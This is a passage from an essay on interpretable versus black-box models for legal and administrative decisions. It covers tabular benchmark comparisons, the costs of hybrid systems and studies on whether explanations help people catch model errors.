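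Both kinds of model also had a large advantage over a parent planning an appeal, because the labellers counted a fact only if the court used it in its legal reasoning. One of the tree's rules gives a father asking for joint custody an 89% chance of success if the ruling contains at least five more phrases about the parents' relationship that favour joint custody than phrases that weigh against it. A parent can't count those phrases until the court has written them. Split Up's developers left custody out because nobody could list the relevant facts in advance, and the high scores don't show that they were wrong to do so.

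### The gap on tables and text in 2025 and 2026

Large comparisons now cover many datasets at once. *TabArena* (2025) is a public ranking of methods for data in tables, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report its results for 99 entries on 51 datasets. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. It also defines "improvability", which is how much lower the best method's error was than the given method's, averaged over the datasets. The readable entry in this selection is EBM, a popular program for building additive models like Caruana's:

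| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabAbax | No | 1,676 | 11.1% |
| XGBoost (tuned) | No | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| EBM (tuned) | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest (tuned) | No | 1,138 | 23.4% |

EBM would be expected to lose about two in three comparisons with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and was for years the usual choice for such data. The improvability figures show that the margins are small, and EBM ranks above the random forest. Evidence like this supports Rudin's claim fairly well for the black-box models available in 2018.

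EBM holds up less well against the newest models. It would be expected to lose to Kumo-Tabular about 99 times in 100. If a dataset's error is 1 minus the AUC, EBM's improvability of 21.2% means that where it scored 0.90, the best method would score about 0.92. Simpler readable models do much worse. In TabArena's 2025 table, a tuned linear model had an improvability of 31.4%, compared with 15.0% for EBM. EBM's figure has probably risen since then because the ranking now includes stronger models.

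Those rivals are mostly tabular foundation models. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, which in TabAbax's case were all artificial. Given a new file of decided cases, such a model uses them as examples and predicts the next outcome without further training. This weakens the traditional argument for simple models on small files. The full table in the late-claim example did badly with 16 cases because it relied on those cases alone, whereas a foundation model also uses patterns from its earlier tables. More than half of the 51 datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows, so the ranking also covers smaller files.

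Even EBM's score may overstate how accurate a readable model can be. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps such programs learn are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what experts know. Koike restricted each pair of facts to a simple hill-shaped surface and came close to the accuracy of the usual models on six datasets. So there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability even among readable models, and a model with 56 curves may take a long time to read.

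Other recent comparisons are more favourable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against the trade-off for additive models. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that fell slightly behind XGBoost on one dataset and matched it on two others. Billa and colleagues also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They included no black boxes, so their results don't show whether readable models are less accurate, but they found no method that was reliably best at yes-or-no predictions. An office that finds one readable model inaccurate should try several others before giving up.

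Defenders of black boxes have a different reply to Rudin, which is to use whatever model works best and explain it with a separate method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recommend this in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, with methods such as LIME, which they developed. They accept that readable models are sometimes just as accurate, but consider it a severe limitation to use nothing else. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests their approach by building a predictor from the explanations and measuring how much accuracy is lost. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, and the predictor built from explanations came close to the black box.

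That defence is respectable but only partly answers Rudin's objection, because an explanation can still be wrong for a particular claimant when the average loss is small. The study also mentions a programming error, caught during development, that reversed the direction of every LIME explanation. The error would not have affected the black box's predictions, so only a check on the explanations could have revealed it.

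The gap is harder to measure on text, because a person or program must first turn the text into facts that a readable model can use. Hybrids' results vary with the task. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tests, written rules did about as well as a language model alone on hearsay, but very badly on respiratory infections. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains for images, and proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies a similar idea to tables, predicting each outcome from the most similar past cases. Lawyers would find this form of explanation familiar, but they would still want to know why the cases count as similar.

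### Expert labour and cases outside the rules

A hybrid system also takes expert time. At 24 minutes per ruling, labelling the Spanish appeals took about 750 hours, or twice that if each of the two readers needed 24 minutes. This work was needed to use legally meaningful factors instead of raw text, and it isn't specific to explainable models, since the neural networks in that study needed the same labels. A readable model adds the work of choosing its form and checking the result. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before software helped. Rudin thinks such effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision, but admits that many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

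The remaining cost comes from cases that the rules can't express. A careful program refers them to a person, and its published accuracy then covers only the cases it kept. Suppose the rules decide 80% of claims and get 97% of those right, while officials get 85% of the referred claims right. The office as a whole is right in

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 85% = 94.6%

of claims. A network that decided every claim with 95% accuracy would be slightly better, although 97% looks like the higher figure. The officials' time is a further expense. On the other hand, people may be exactly what the unusual claims need, and a network gives an answer to those too, with no sign that anything is unusual.

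It is worse when a program applies its rules to a case they don't fit. A readable model helps here because a reader can notice what is missing. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. She suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they would see in a model they could read.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. What counts as similar depends on the decision. An AUC of 0.900 against 0.917 might be close enough for a mobile phone contract but not for screening cancer patients. The proposal also compares models only on accuracy, whereas the pneumonia researchers gave up accuracy because they feared errors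 that the test couldn't detect.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The pneumonia team had months to study a model and doctors to consult. An official with forty claims to decide in a morning can't study a model that way, and experiments with people in that position are much less encouraging.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people in a series of experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants could see its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers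 suspected that the extra information had distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms.

Even the data scientists an office would hire to check its system may misread explanations of the system's conclusions. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about the outputs of additive models and SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much.

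The best medical evidence again involves pneumonia. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the design tested explanations, in the form of highlighted areas on the chest X-ray. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time:

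| AI prediction | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The highlights could have warned clinicians that the biased model was using the wrong features, but they recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a gain that could be due to chance. Clinicians still did far worse with the biased model and its explanations than with no model.

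Written explanations can persuade people to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Adding an explanation made them rely more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

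Explanations can make final decisions more accurate just by making officials agree with the system more often, even if the officials catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a system is right about 85% of yes-or-no claims, and officials accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their final decisions are right in 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 74% of claims. If explanations raise the acceptance rates to 90% and 75%, that figure rises to about 80%. Officials now catch only 25% of the system's errors instead of 40%, but the office might still conclude from the higher accuracy that the explanations are working. Accepting every answer unread would raise accuracy further, to 85%.

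Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people followed bad advice less often when they were given explanations, because checking a suggested path is much less work than solving the maze. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes.

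This fits Branting's finding that highlighted passages did not demonstrably help people with domain-name disputes. A highlight shows where to look, but the reader still has to do the legal analysis. A trace that gives "the office did not know about your admission" as the reason for a refusal is more like the path through a hard maze, because an official can check it against the phone log in a minute. The reason "past contributions are rewarded" gives the official nothing to check. However, mazes are very different from pension claims, and an official who is behind schedule may not open the phone log at all.
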